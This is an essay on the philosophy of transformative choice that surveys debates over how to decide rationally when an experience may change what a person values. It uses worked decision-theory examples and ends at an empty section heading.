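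How much this helps depends on where those credences come from. With the invented figures, applying stops being the better option once the applicant's credence in the gloomier set passes about 0.11. An applicant with good evidence about anxious parents can tell whether their credence is above or below that threshold, but one with no evidence would be guessing. This is a real problem, though it isn't unique to new kinds of experience. As Pettigrew notes, a doctor who knows only that a treatment cured 98% of trial patients has the same problem, because the doctor's own patient may belong to a group that responds differently.

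Fine-graining also requires the person to list the possibilities. According to Villiger (2024), Steele and Stefánsson see transformative choice as one case of the wider problem of how to act rationally under "awareness growth", an expansion in the range of outcomes a person can conceive of. Joan can list being lonely, bored or content, but she wouldn't think to include sitting up all night with a neighbour's ewe and being happier than she has been in years.

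Pettigrew's list helps a little here because it is a list of utilities, and the utility of the night with the ewe may already be on it. But Joan chose her credences based on the outcomes she could imagine, and one she hasn't imagined could be better or worse than anything on the list. Reports from people who moved earlier partly make up for this, since they have already experienced the surprises and taken them into account. The problem is worst for the first people to try something, because they have nobody to ask.

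Even people who cannot know what an experience will be like may know enough to choose. Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, argues that some general facts are true of every kind of experience, so a person always knows at least the rough shape of the range of utilities an experience could have. They can compare that range with an alternative they know well. If the alternative is terrible, for example, most of the range may lie above it. Villiger applies this approach to gender transition, about which McKinnon had already made a similar argument. Many trans people suffer from severe depression and are at risk of suicide before they transition, so transitioning can be rational for them even if they don't know exactly what it will be like.

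### Authenticity

Paul allows that people can form credences about their own utilities in this way, but she objects to the kind of choice that results. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and imagines eating each, whereas someone who decides whether to become a parent by looking at other parents' ratings has, in Paul's view, left their own perspective out of the decision. She calls such a choice inauthentic and warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Villiger (2024) explains that even a person who miraculously knew an outcome's subjective value without imagining it would not be choosing authentically in Paul's sense.

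Paul gives the example of Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues disagree because Anne's utility depends on her own preferences. In their view, she has learned something about how a child would satisfy those preferences and changed her mind accordingly. They grant that authenticity may require people to aim at satisfying their own preferences, but see no reason why it should limit how people find out what would satisfy those preferences.

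Pettigrew similarly distinguishes consulting parents' ratings from settling a moral question by going along with the majority. A person who follows the majority may be shirking, because the majority's opinion isn't evidence of what that person thinks is right. People who consult parents' ratings do so because the ratings are evidence about their own utilities.

These replies seem right about whose values guide the choice, but the two ways of choosing still differ in one respect. If Joan can imagine village life, she can say what she wants from it, such as the dark, the quiet and being on good terms with the postman. If she goes because most people like her were glad they went, she has reason to think she would be glad too, but she couldn't say what she would like about it. Paul and her critics disagree about whether that makes the decision less Joan's own. Often it doesn't seem to, as when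 people take a friend's word about a film partly because they don't want to know what happens in it.

In the 2024 overview, Villiger summarises his own proposal that a person can reflect on their past and present desires and also use testimony. He argues that the resulting choice can be both rational and authentic, even by Paul's standard. This approach suits someone like Joan if she has always wanted to know her neighbours and can ask whether people in the village know theirs.

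### How well people forecast their feelings

Paul's case for imagining would be stronger if people were good at imagining how familiar experiences will feel. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested whether people imagine familiar experiences any better than transformative ones. They measured imagining by affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own future feelings. In a typical study, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event such as a football game, and another group reports how happy they are afterward. The two groups' answers would match if people could foresee their feelings perfectly, but people usually expect events to affect them more than they do.

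Mathony and Messerli started with the 84 studies in an earlier meta-analysis and excluded those that measured particular emotions rather than general happiness. They classed a study as transformative if the event it examined met both of Paul's definitions, as a serious disease might. This left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of non-transformative ones, with 4,104 participants.

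The average error was 0.7057 for the transformative experiences and 0.6969 for the others. These are standardised effect sizes, and values between 0.5 and 0.8 count as medium. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.486). A further test indicated that it was smaller than 0.24 (p < 0.001), which the researchers had taken as the smallest difference that would matter.

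Mathony and Messerli conclude that, if forecasting is a fair measure of imagining, the transformative nature of an experience isn't what makes people imagine it inaccurately. They concede that some participants may not have imagined the experience at all, relying instead on what they knew about how people generally react. In that case the studies would support Dougherty and colleagues, because ordinary evidence would work as well for new kinds of experience as for familiar ones, but they would not count against Paul's claim about imagination. Paul also denies that subjective value is just pleasure, so a happiness rating may not capture all of it.

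The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because the statistical tests are based on the number of participants, and people in the same study were mostly forecasting the same sort of event. One side has only four studies, so a fifth, such as one on first-time parents, could shift its average a good deal.

Still, the result is awkward for Paul, because people misjudged the familiar events about as much. If imagining an outcome makes a choice more rational or more authentic, it apparently doesn't do so by making people's forecasts more accurate.

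### How much the feel of an outcome counts

Joan might not need to know what life in the village would feel like if other things matter enough. Kauppinen thinks that big life choices should depend on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and fits their commitments, not on how the life feels. Others, including Bykvist and Stefánsson, make the milder claim that values other than how an experience feels can be enough for a rational choice. According to Villiger's 2024 summary, this holds at least for people who are not "texture fetishists", meaning people who care a great deal about exactly what an experience is like.

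Reuter and Messerli studied how much different criteria matter in such decisions. Their results suggest that subjective value often makes no difference to how people's options rank, even when the choice is whether to have a child. Their model scores each option from 0 to 1 on several criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that subjective value carries a fifth of the total weight, and that the other criteria together contribute 0.5 to the total for having a child and 0.2 to the total for not having one. Even if parenthood felt as bad as possible and childlessness as good as possible, the totals would be 0.5 and 0.4, so having a child would still rank higher.

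In *Rational transformative decision-making*, Villiger (2023) objects that this works only because of the cap. The model records whether an outcome meets a criterion. If the scores instead recorded how much value an outcome provides, nobody would know how high or low the unknown score might go, and it could outweigh all the others. This objection would be decisive if people knew nothing about the range, but a prospective parent who has listened to a few hundred parents knows something about it. On Villiger's own 2021 argument, even a person who has listened to none knows its rough shape.

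People may also give subjective value little weight for a bad reason. Chituc, Paul and Crockett, in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, suggest that findings like Reuter and Messerli's reflect the evaluability bias, a tendency to give more weight to what is easy to assess than to what one cares about most. Joan can compare the two rents to the penny but cannot judge the quiet, so she may decide by the rent even if the quiet matters more to her. Chituc, Paul and Crockett also found that people rated subjective value as important and said they would pay a great deal to learn it. Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024), in *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*, report further experiments that they take to support both the worry about the bias and the claim that people care about subjective value.

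If they are right, the low weight people give to subjective value is poor evidence that they don't care about it, and advising Joan to go by what she knows encourages a habit she probably already has. But people will also pay for information in ordinary uncertain choices, as Joan would have if her cousin could have told her for certain whether the country suited her. So Paul can use these experiments to defend her assumption that subjective value matters to people, but she needs a separate argument that they can't choose rationally without knowing it.

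### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still choose rationally by choosing for the sake of what she calls revelation, the discovery of what an experience is like. The traveller in Thailand should ask whether to discover the taste of durian or avoid discovering it. The value of the discovery doesn't depend on whether the taste is lovely or vile. Similarly, Joan would ask whether she wants to find out what life in a village is like. She can answer that without being able to imagine that life.

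Pettigrew replies that eating durian for the first time and discovering its taste are the same outcome, so redescribing it does not change its value. If Joan cared before about whether she would enjoy the village, she still does. Paul is in effect proposing to ignore everything about the outcome except its novelty, and Pettigrew thinks this is no more justified than ignoring everything except its moral value.

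Villiger (2024) lists three main criticisms of the proposal. First, Paul rejects deciding by known values because the unknown subjective value might outweigh them, but she gives no reason why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it isn't clear what sort of value discovery has. If it lies in what the new experience is like, the person can't know it beforehand. If it lies in something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, it is another of the known values that Paul says are not enough. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options. A couple who can afford to adopt a child or to emigrate, but not both, would discover something new either way.

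Revelation is easiest to accept as a reason for choosing when the experience is brief and the person can go back to how things were. Curiosity is a good reason to order durian for breakfast. It may also be a good enough reason for Joan to go, if her employer will let her return after a year. It is a worse reason to become a vampire, because a curious person would presumably also want to know whether being one is horrible. The couple with the savings may find Arvan's advice more useful than Paul's. Arvan thinks that people facing experiences they can't anticipate should cultivate resilience and accept that they can plan a life only up to a point.

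## What changes when an experience changes who someone is

Joan's decision gets harder if a year in the village may also change what she wants. How much this should worry her depends on how deep the change would be. People's preferences change all the time, and we usually don't think this makes them different people.

### Core preferences

Suppose Joan used to visit her mother by train and now drives, because the village has no station. She wants to see her mother as much as ever. Only her beliefs about the best way to get there have changed, so this is learning, even if it looks like a new fondness for cars. A new liking for damson jam would change her utilities, but little else in her life would depend on it.

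A core preference is one that many other preferences depend on. *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self* (Crone, 2020) interprets Paul's core preferences as the things a person cares about most, which shape their everyday decisions and priorities. If Joan stopped caring about getting ahead at work and began to care about being someone her neighbours can rely on, she would also change her mind about working overtime, answering the door during supper, and how to spend her Sundays.

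Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, described a mechanism for this sort of change nearly thirty years before Paul's book. It involves three levels. The top level consists of general principles of rationality, such as maximising expected utility, and these may stay the same. The bottom level consists of a person's particular credences and utilities. Changes here can spread, as when someone hears that the bus has stopped running and revises a dozen plans, but in principle the new credences and utilities follow from the old ones and the news. The middle level is how a person arrives at credences and utilities, including how they divide up the world and what they notice as evidence. Ullmann-Margalit thinks a big decision changes this middle level, and she compares the effect to a gestalt switch, as when a person looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces. So many values change at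 once, along with the connections between them, that nobody could calculate the new set from the old.

For example, when a neighbour asks Joan where she was yesterday, she might take it as prying if she has just arrived, but as kindness a year later. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, a personal transformation can change credences as well as utilities, without new evidence. Joan's later belief that her neighbours are kind might then be no better supported than her earlier belief that they were nosy, though it would feel to her like something she had learned.

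### How large the change has to be

Philosophers disagree about how much has to change before an experience counts as personally transformative. Carel and Kidd (*Expanding transformative experience*, 2019) point out that almost any change in a person's desires, values or goals could qualify if looked at closely enough, since people update these a little every day. They count small changes when enough of them add up. Crone is stricter. She would hesitate to call it a transformation when new parents go out less, take more care of their health and lose interest in some old pursuits but keep all their moral and political beliefs. Becoming a vampire does seem to qualify, but she thinks the word probably fits far fewer cases than Paul assumes.

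Chang's *Transformative Choices* discusses a move to the country. Chang writes that someone who moves may keep all their general principles and still go from being an overcommitted person who never stops to being the sort who sits on a porch swing and enjoys the sunset. Chang counts this as a change in who they are. So Joan's year might be transformative by Chang's standard and not by Crone's, even if Chang and Crone agreed on every fact about it.

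A threshold would be hard to set because a change can be large in at least two ways. It can affect many preferences, or it can affect one that a great deal depends on, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. Which preferences are central also varies from person to person. Joan's brother doesn't need a threshold, though. He needs to know whether she has changed her mind about whatever made her want to keep the flat. If she wanted it because of her old job and no longer cares about that job, her values have changed in the way that matters for the flat, even if little else about her has changed.

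### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The smallest decisions are those in which a person has no preference between the options, as when choosing from a bowl of identical sweets. The biggest, which she calls cases of *opting*, are likely to change the core of a person's beliefs and utilities. They are also irrevocable, because going back is impossible or would take far too great a sacrifice. The person making the decision knows all this and believes they have a real choice. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and the Zionist pioneers who left everything behind in the 1920s to become the "New Jews" of their ideals. People who opt tend to keep thinking about the option they rejected. A mathematician who could have been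 a concert pianist may go on judging their life by comparison with the one they gave up.

People can also go through the same change without opting. They *convert* when they know their lives are about to change but feel they have no choice, as Ullmann-Margalit suspects Tolstoy did when he went to live among the peasants. They *drift* when they make a series of decisions without noticing that any of them is big, as someone might while becoming addicted to a drug.

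People who opt have to decide with their current beliefs and desires, even though each option would give them new ones that they can't foresee. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice, finding the best option, doesn't apply to such cases. But people who can't choose optimally may still choose reasonably, or at least not madly. She leaves open how far opting can be reasonable, though she thinks one reasonable strategy is to break the decision into small, reversible steps. Someone offered a professorship in a country they have never visited could teach there for a term, then bring their family for a year, and only then decide.

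Joan's year was a trial of this kind, and it shows a weakness in the strategy. She was free to move back at the end, but if the year changed what she cared about, she judged the trial by values it had changed. Ullmann-Margalit herself says that after a change of core, a person can wish to be back as they were only in the way that one can wish to be a Rothschild. People also drift through a series of small steps. Unlike a drifter, Joan knew what the steps might add up to, so before she left she could have written down what would count as the trial going badly.

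Chang doubts that big decisions are beyond the usual theory, because a person can choose by their present preferences if these take account of how their preferences may change. Someone who dreads having a child might talk to parents who once felt the same and are now delighted, and might come to prefer taking the risk. They might still prefer not to if they fear being happy but deluded. This reply seems good where people can find out roughly how they would change, but weaker for someone who, as Ullmann-Margalit supposes, has no way to tell what their new outlook would be.

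Even when someone foresees exactly how an experience will change them, it can be hard to say whether they chose rightly. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. Because he had correctly predicted how he would change, misinformation can't explain why he was now content to be boring. Ullmann-Margalit asks who can say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

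### The Russian nobleman

A character in a 1984 story by Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tries to settle that question in advance. He is a young Russian nobleman and committed socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and he realises that he may lose his ideals when the money comes. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In Chang's account, he wants the wealth to go to the peasants, so he sets up a contract that only his wife can revoke and gets her to agree that she never will.

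Suppose years later he asks her to revoke it. If she takes the young man at his word, the person asking is a stranger who can't release her from a promise to her husband. But he is also the man she has been married to all this time. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that the young nobleman has put his wife in an impossible position, since she must wrong either the young man she made the promise to or the older man who is now her husband.

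It would help to know what, if anything, went wrong with the older man. When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, he expected the sirens' song to drive him mad, and nobody thinks the crew should have untied him when he begged. Korsgaard thinks the young nobleman has to regard his future preferences as irrational too. Chang disagrees, because a man can keep most of his fortune without being irrational, and we can suppose he isn't being immoral either. In that case the younger and older man just want different things, and the contract protects the younger man's wishes only because he acted first.

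The young man is telling his wife which of his values he considers essential, but his instruction can't by itself make the older man someone else. The older man could say with equal conviction that the hothead who signed the contract was never really him.

### Whether the later person is someone else

Crone separates two things people could mean when they say that an experience made someone a different person. They could mean that the person's personality changed, or that one person ceased to exist and another began. Philosophers call the second, literal meaning the Replacement Model. Ullmann-Margalit and Paul sometimes write in a way that suggests it, but Paul says that the person is strictly speaking the same, and Ullmann-Margalit explains in *Big Decisions* that she means "personality identity", not the personal identity that Parfit wrote about.

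If the Replacement Model were literally true, the later Joan would be free to live as she liked, but she would have no right to give up the flat, because the lease would belong to somebody else. The nobleman's contract would work like a will. Crone thinks the model clashes with how people talk. A new mother might say, "Before I gave birth I didn't know how this would change me", using "I" for the woman before and after the birth. This isn't decisive, since a replacement who had inherited the memories would presumably talk the same way. Crone's other argument, which seems stronger, is that anyone who claims a transformative experience creates a new person needs an independent account of what makes someone the same person over time. Saying that they are a new person because the experience transformed them only repeats the claim.

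In *Transformed By Faith*, Chan (2019) argues that a person can survive an experience and still become someone new, because their practical identity changes (as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view). A practical identity consists of things like core preferences, life goals and ways of dealing with the world, and Chan thinks it is what matters for self-interest. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth trying to believe in God. If faith would change a non-believer's practical identity, the happiness would go to someone who isn't them in the relevant sense, so the wager gives them no self-interested reason to believe.

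On Chan's view, Joan still holds the lease and the right to end it, but her contentment in the village doesn't show that the move was good for the Joan who was deciding whether to go. This conclusion is hard to limit to cases like Joan's. A reckless twenty-year-old may have little in common with the careful person who will one day draw their pension, yet most people would say that the pension is good for the twenty-year-old. Chan could reply that only drastic changes stop a later benefit from counting as good for the earlier self, but then it matters a great deal that Chan gives no threshold for how drastic a change must be.

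*Choosing to be changed* also relies on practical identity, but uses it to guide the decision. On this account, a person should consult the values, commitments and social roles they endorse now, because these can justify the choice however the experience changes the person. In one example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a war-torn part of Syria. If she goes because of what being a doctor means to her, and comes home two years later wanting nothing more to do with medicine, the change doesn't show that she was wrong to go. By the same reasoning, Joan's letter doesn't show that her old instruction was a mistake.

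Paul makes a different claim, that people can't imagine taking up the point of view of a later self who is different enough from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes this from imagining one's present self in a future situation. David Velleman draws a similar contrast between imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz and imagining being Napoleon. Before she leaves, Joan can picture herself reading the parish newsletter, but as a bored visitor from the city. On Paul's account, she may be unable to imagine being a later self who reads it with interest.

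If so, the earlier Joan's dismay at how she may come to live is weak evidence against living that way, because she is judging it from outside. The encyclopedia describes the barrier as running in both directions. The later Joan may find it just as hard to see why she ever wanted to keep the flat. Unless memory helps her more than imagination helped her earlier self, that difficulty is no reason to dismiss the old instruction.

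Whether people think someone has become a different person depends partly on whether they like the change. The encyclopedia reports that Strohminger and Nichols (2014) and Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2020) both found that people treat moral traits and personality as most central to who someone is. In the later study, people also judged a change more drastic if it affected something they saw as causing much of the rest of a person's life, as being a philosopher might. They judged negative or unwanted changes more drastic than positive or wanted ones. The proposed explanation is that people expect to improve with age, so getting worse doesn't fit their picture of themselves.

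This applies to the nobleman, who expects to lose a moral ideal and thinks the loss would be a change for the worse. He is therefore likely to feel that he is about to be replaced. His older self, who presumably thinks he grew up, would be less inclined to see a break. So the feeling that a later self would be a stranger may express disapproval of that self's values. If it does, it isn't a separate reason to disregard what the later self chooses.

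### Slow changes and unchosen ones

Paul's main examples are experiences that people choose, but Carel and Kidd think that many, if not most, transformations are unchosen. Some are unintended results of an action, as when someone runs into the road to save a child, is hit by a car, and loses the ability to walk. Other people or events force the rest on a person. Carel and Kidd's example is Primo Levi's imprisonment in Auschwitz.

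The person disabled in the road accident did not agree to become disabled, but the values they have afterwards are still theirs. If they now care more about disability rights than about their old career, nobody would tell them to defer to the values they had before the accident. Levi wrote that his past, taken as a whole, had made him "richer and surer". Carel and Kidd quote this and still class the change in him as deeply negative. The two judgments can be consistent, because a person can stand by what they have become and still think that nobody should have to become it that way.

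With gradual change, it may be impossible to say where the earlier self stops and the later one starts. Carel and Kidd describe a White person living in a non-White neighbourhood who sees officials dismiss the residents and the police treat young people roughly. Each incident seems isolated at first, but over time the person comes to see them as evidence of racism. Carel and Kidd attribute this change to socialisation, which brings people's values closer to those of the people around them. But the person has also seen many incidents, and might simply have learned what was going on. Gradual change need not involve a decision, and the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally become parents or pilgrims without ever deciding to.

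Moving somewhere new may have a similar effect. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Joan's employer picked her village, so if her values have moved towards her neighbours', it can't be because she chose a village whose values she already shared.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers don't know whether personal transformation is usually sudden or gradual, partly because they can rarely produce it on demand. Psychedelic drugs are an exception, and laboratory studies have recorded both epistemic and personal transformations after people took them. Yudkin and colleagues (2022) studied naturally occurring transformative experiences at secular gatherings that lasted several days, and how these experiences related to people's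 concern for others. Such a relation could arise because the gatherings made people kinder, or because kinder people are more likely to feel transformed. It also wouldn't show whether those who changed had come to value other people more or had learned something about them.

Hechtlinger and colleagues (2024) used people's own accounts of their experiences. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, Hechtlinger agrees that major life decisions can often change what it is like to be you. The examples include moving abroad, changing careers, becoming a parent and reporting a sexual assault. Reporting an assault differs from the philosophers' usual cases because the event most likely to have changed the person came before the decision, and reporting it may change them again.

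### When choosing does the changing

In all these cases, something that happens to a person changes them. Chang thinks a choice can also change a person directly, before it has any consequences. She starts from the idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. (If they were equally good, an extra ten pounds a month on one side ought to settle the matter, and with careers or children it usually doesn't.) Suppose having a child and not having one are on a par for someone, so their existing reasons can't settle the choice. Chang thinks they can then commit themselves to, for example, forming a bond with a child, and that this commitment gives them a new reason to have one. In her view, reasons of this kind make up a person's character, so the person has changed who they are by choosing.

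Chang argues that commitments count only when the other reasons don't settle the choice. This is her reply to the objection that people could give themselves a reason to do anything by choosing it. If having a child would make someone suicidal, committing to it can't give them most reason to do it. Many people also never commit. They go along with their friends or pick an option arbitrarily, and if they change, it is because of what happens next.

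This adds a third explanation of Joan's letter. She may have committed herself to the village, and so have a reason to stay that she didn't have the day before. But a commitment alone couldn't explain the letter. When she left, she put the city at 5 and the village at 2, and on Chang's view a commitment can settle a choice only between options that are on a par. Something else must first have put the village on a par with the city, and that could have been learning, a change in her values, or both.

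A sceptic might also suggest that Joan only noticed a preference she already had, rather than creating a reason. *Big Decisions* quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin when you can't make up your mind, because while it is in the air you suddenly know what you are hoping for. If Joan tossed a coin at the end of her year and found herself hoping for the village, she would learn what she wanted, but not how she had come to want it.

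## Whether a change of values can be a kind of learning

So far we have treated Joan's credences and utilities as separate, and either could have changed during her year in the village. Some philosophers reject this separation because they think a person's values are estimates of how good things really are. On their view, Joan couldn't come to value village life more without changing her mind about how good it is. Every change of values would then be a change of belief, and her brother would only need to ask whether she had changed her mind for good reasons.

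### Values as estimates

In chapter 5 of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew calls this view the One True Utility Solution and its supporters objectivists. (The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it.) Objectivists suppose that there is one correct utility function, which gives the real worth of every outcome, and that people are unsure which function it is. A person's own utility for an outcome is the average of the figures that the candidate functions give it, with each candidate weighted by the person's credence that it is the correct one:

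Uₐ(s) = Σ Pₐ(OU is correct) × OUₐ(s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world, and OU is a candidate for the correct utility function. Pₐ is the person's credence on the supposition that they do *a*, and the sum covers every candidate they haven't ruled out.

Suppose Joan thinks that village life is really worth either 10 or 0, and her credence in 10 rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over the year. Its utility for her then rises from 2 to 9, the same rise as on the value-change reading. On that reading, she already knew what village life was like. An objectivist can accept this and add that she was unsure how much such a life is worth.

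People sometimes describe a change in their values as something they learned. Pettigrew imagines a new parent saying, "Holding my baby for the first time taught me the importance of family." He also imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. An objectivist would say that she used to be confident that a musician's life was worth a great deal and has since become confident that it isn't.

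In Pettigrew's own method, by contrast, a person is unsure how much they would value being a parent, not how much being a parent is really worth.

### The Reflection Principle

If values are a kind of belief, it is easier to say whether a person should choose by their past, present or future values. Someone planning a picnic for Saturday relies on today's beliefs about the weather, which already take account of last week's beliefs and of anything they can guess about what they will believe on Saturday.

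In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how present credences should take account of future ones. According to the Reflection Principle, a person's present credence in any claim X should equal their present expectation of their future credence in it:

P(X) = Σ P(Pᵢ will be my credences) × Pᵢ(X)

Someone who is certain that tomorrow they will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident now. If they think they are equally likely to end up at 60% or 70%, they should be 65% confident now. The idea is that tomorrow they will know everything they know today, and perhaps more.

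Pettigrew applies the principle to values with the case of Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She doesn't much mind either way, but she has seen how people's values develop in their twenties, and she expects that by 30 she will value an army career either very highly or hardly at all. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and that enlisting would not affect which one happens.

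One candidate utility function assigns 9 to being a soldier and the other assigns 1, while both assign 5 to civilian life. Effie has a credence of 0.5 in each, so enlisting has a utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 for her, the same as staying a civilian. By 30 she will have a credence of 0.9 in one of the candidates. Enlisting will then have a utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 if she has come to admire soldiering, or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 if she has turned against it.

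| | Credence that soldiering is worth 9 | Utility of enlisting | Utility of civilian life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires soldiering | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she disapproves of it | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Average of the two later selves | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

(The online draft of the book gives 1.8 and 8.2 for civilian life at 30. That is a slip, since both candidates put it at 5.)

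So Effie gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or her expectation of her later values. Pettigrew proves that the two methods always agree for a person who satisfies the Reflection Principle and believes that which utility function is correct is independent of the state of the world.

She might still do better to wait. If the army would take her at 30, she could decide then, enlisting if she had come to admire soldiering and otherwise staying a civilian. By her present credences, that plan is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, compared with 5 for deciding today, provided that waiting does her no harm and any change of mind comes from learning. Joan had the same sort of reason to want her cousin's answer before she moved. Someone who expects only their tastes to change has no such reason to wait, at least by their present tastes.

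### Changes a person can see coming

Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can arrange for his pension scheme to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He can't reverse the decision later. He would like to make the arrangement, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

In objectivist terms, he now has a high credence that giving the money to charity is better than giving it to his children, but he knows that this credence will fall. Suppose it is 0.8 today and he is certain it will be 0.3 when he retires. By the Reflection Principle, his credence should already be 0.3, so he should turn the offer down.

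Fernando knows which way his values will change, while Effie doesn't. A person who expects to learn something can expect their credence to move, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probability, have to balance out. If Fernando knew that he would later find evidence in favour of his children, that knowledge would itself be evidence in their favour, and he should already have taken it into account. As the philosopher Ray Briggs has pointed out, a person automatically satisfies the Reflection Principle if they are certain that they will revise their credences only by Bayes' rule, using evidence they have learned for certain. So someone who foresees a drift in their values and doesn't adjust to it now isn't treating the drift as learning.

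This is useful to Joan's brother. When she left, her credence that village life is worth 10 was 0.2. If she expected any change of mind to come from learning, she could have given at most about a 22% chance to ending the year at 0.9, because 0.22 × 0.9 is already about 0.2. But she told him to keep the flat whatever she might say after a year in the village. If that was because she thought she would probably come round to village life, then her own credences imply that coming round wouldn't be learning.

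She could have been wrong about that, as could Fernando. He may have watched dozens of thoughtful people lose interest in charity when they retired without ever asking whether they had noticed something. His later change might then be learning, and his mistake would be not having learned it sooner. A probable change is also easy to mistake for drift. If Joan had started at 0.6, she could have thought it 90% likely that she would rise to 0.65 and 10% likely that she would fall to 0.15, because the probability-weighted average would still be 0.6.

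A lack of drift also doesn't show that a change is learning. If Effie were going to toss a coin at 30 and take one of two pills, one that makes people admire soldiering and one that makes them despise it, every figure in the table would be the same. But she would no longer have any reason to put off her choice until then.

### When the later self is no better informed

Pettigrew thinks that Fernando can keep his present credences and that the Reflection Principle has exceptions. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know from experience that in ten minutes they will be very confident that they are floating in outer space, but they shouldn't become confident of it now. People have reason to defer to a later self who is better informed, and this later self won't be better informed, at least about where their body is.

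The Weak Reflection Principle deals with the mushrooms, because it requires a person to bring their present credences into line with their expected future ones only if they know that the future ones will be rational and that they will reach them by a rational process. Pettigrew says that the natural reaction to Fernando is to think his drift irrational, in which case Fernando can ignore it and sign up for the donations. That reaction takes a good deal for granted, because the story doesn't explain what goes wrong with Fernando as he gets older. The retired Fernando might say that putting strangers first was easy when his children didn't yet have rent to pay.

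The case of Fernando's partner, Franklin, is a problem even for the weaker principle. Franklin can give a tenth of his pension to health charities, to educational charities or to neither. He now prefers health to education, and either to giving nothing. He knows he will put education first when he retires. He thinks both rankings are reasonable, and so is the way he will move from one to the other. The weaker principle implies that he ought to put education first today, but it doesn't seem irrational for him to keep preferring health.

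The same thing can happen with ordinary beliefs if a body of evidence sometimes permits more than one credence. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47, and someone moves gradually from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. Pettigrew thinks they can know beforehand that they will do this and still be rational throughout. A predictable change can therefore be rational without being learning, so the fact that Joan's brother finds nothing unreasonable in how she changed doesn't show whether she learned anything.

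What a later self will think is still evidence, but how much it should influence someone depends on how reliable they think that self is. Pettigrew illustrates this with a case from Titelbaum and Kopec. Ten people with the same evidence judge whether a hypothesis is true. Nine of them will be right and one will be wrong, but nobody can predict which one. Someone in the group who judges the hypothesis true should be 90% confident of it. If they then ask one of the others at random and that person disagrees, they should drop to 50%, since the two are equally likely to be wrong. If that person agrees, they should rise to 100%. They don't adopt the other person's credence in either case, since it was 10% when that person disagreed and 90% when they agreed.

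The nine others could just as well be nine of one's own future selves. Franklin should treat his forecast the same way. He should move some way towards favouring education now if he thinks retired people understand better what schooling does for a life, but he can keep his current view if he thinks they understand it no better than he does. Either way, he then chooses using the credences he has after considering the forecast.

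### How many facts about value there would have to be

For an objectivist, then, people should go by their present credences, adjusted for what they can foresee. Pettigrew explains why that would be fair to their other selves. Suppose someone has to choose for a group whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. The chooser can listen to everyone and then act on their own best estimate. The others may think the estimate poor, but they can't complain that their interests didn't count. But if the members want different things, the chooser treats them unfairly by going with their own wants, no matter how well they listened. Objectivists think a person's selves disagree only about the facts, whereas Pettigrew thinks they can want different things, and so proposes giving weight to each self's utilities.

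Pettigrew does not dispute that some things are objectively better than others. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But objectivists need many more such facts, including whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether a life among books is better than one spent in nature, and whether health matters more than education. They also need facts about *how much* better each one is, since otherwise there would be no single correct function for people to have credences about.

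An objectivist could make this easier to believe by saying that the facts concern what is good for a particular person, so the village need only be better or worse for Joan. But what is good for Joan presumably depends in part on what she cares about. If the year changed what she cares about, 2 may have been the correct figure when she left and 9 may be correct now, in which case her earlier figure was not a mistake.

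Believing that something is valuable is also different from valuing it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows Samuel Scheffler in dividing valuing into four parts: believing that a thing is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. An expensive trip to Bayreuth for the opera would make sense for Callard's mother, who values opera. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, and people who know her would be mystified if she went. Someone could therefore come to love opera without raising their opinion of it. The objectivist's formula includes only beliefs, so by that formula their values would not have changed.

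### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

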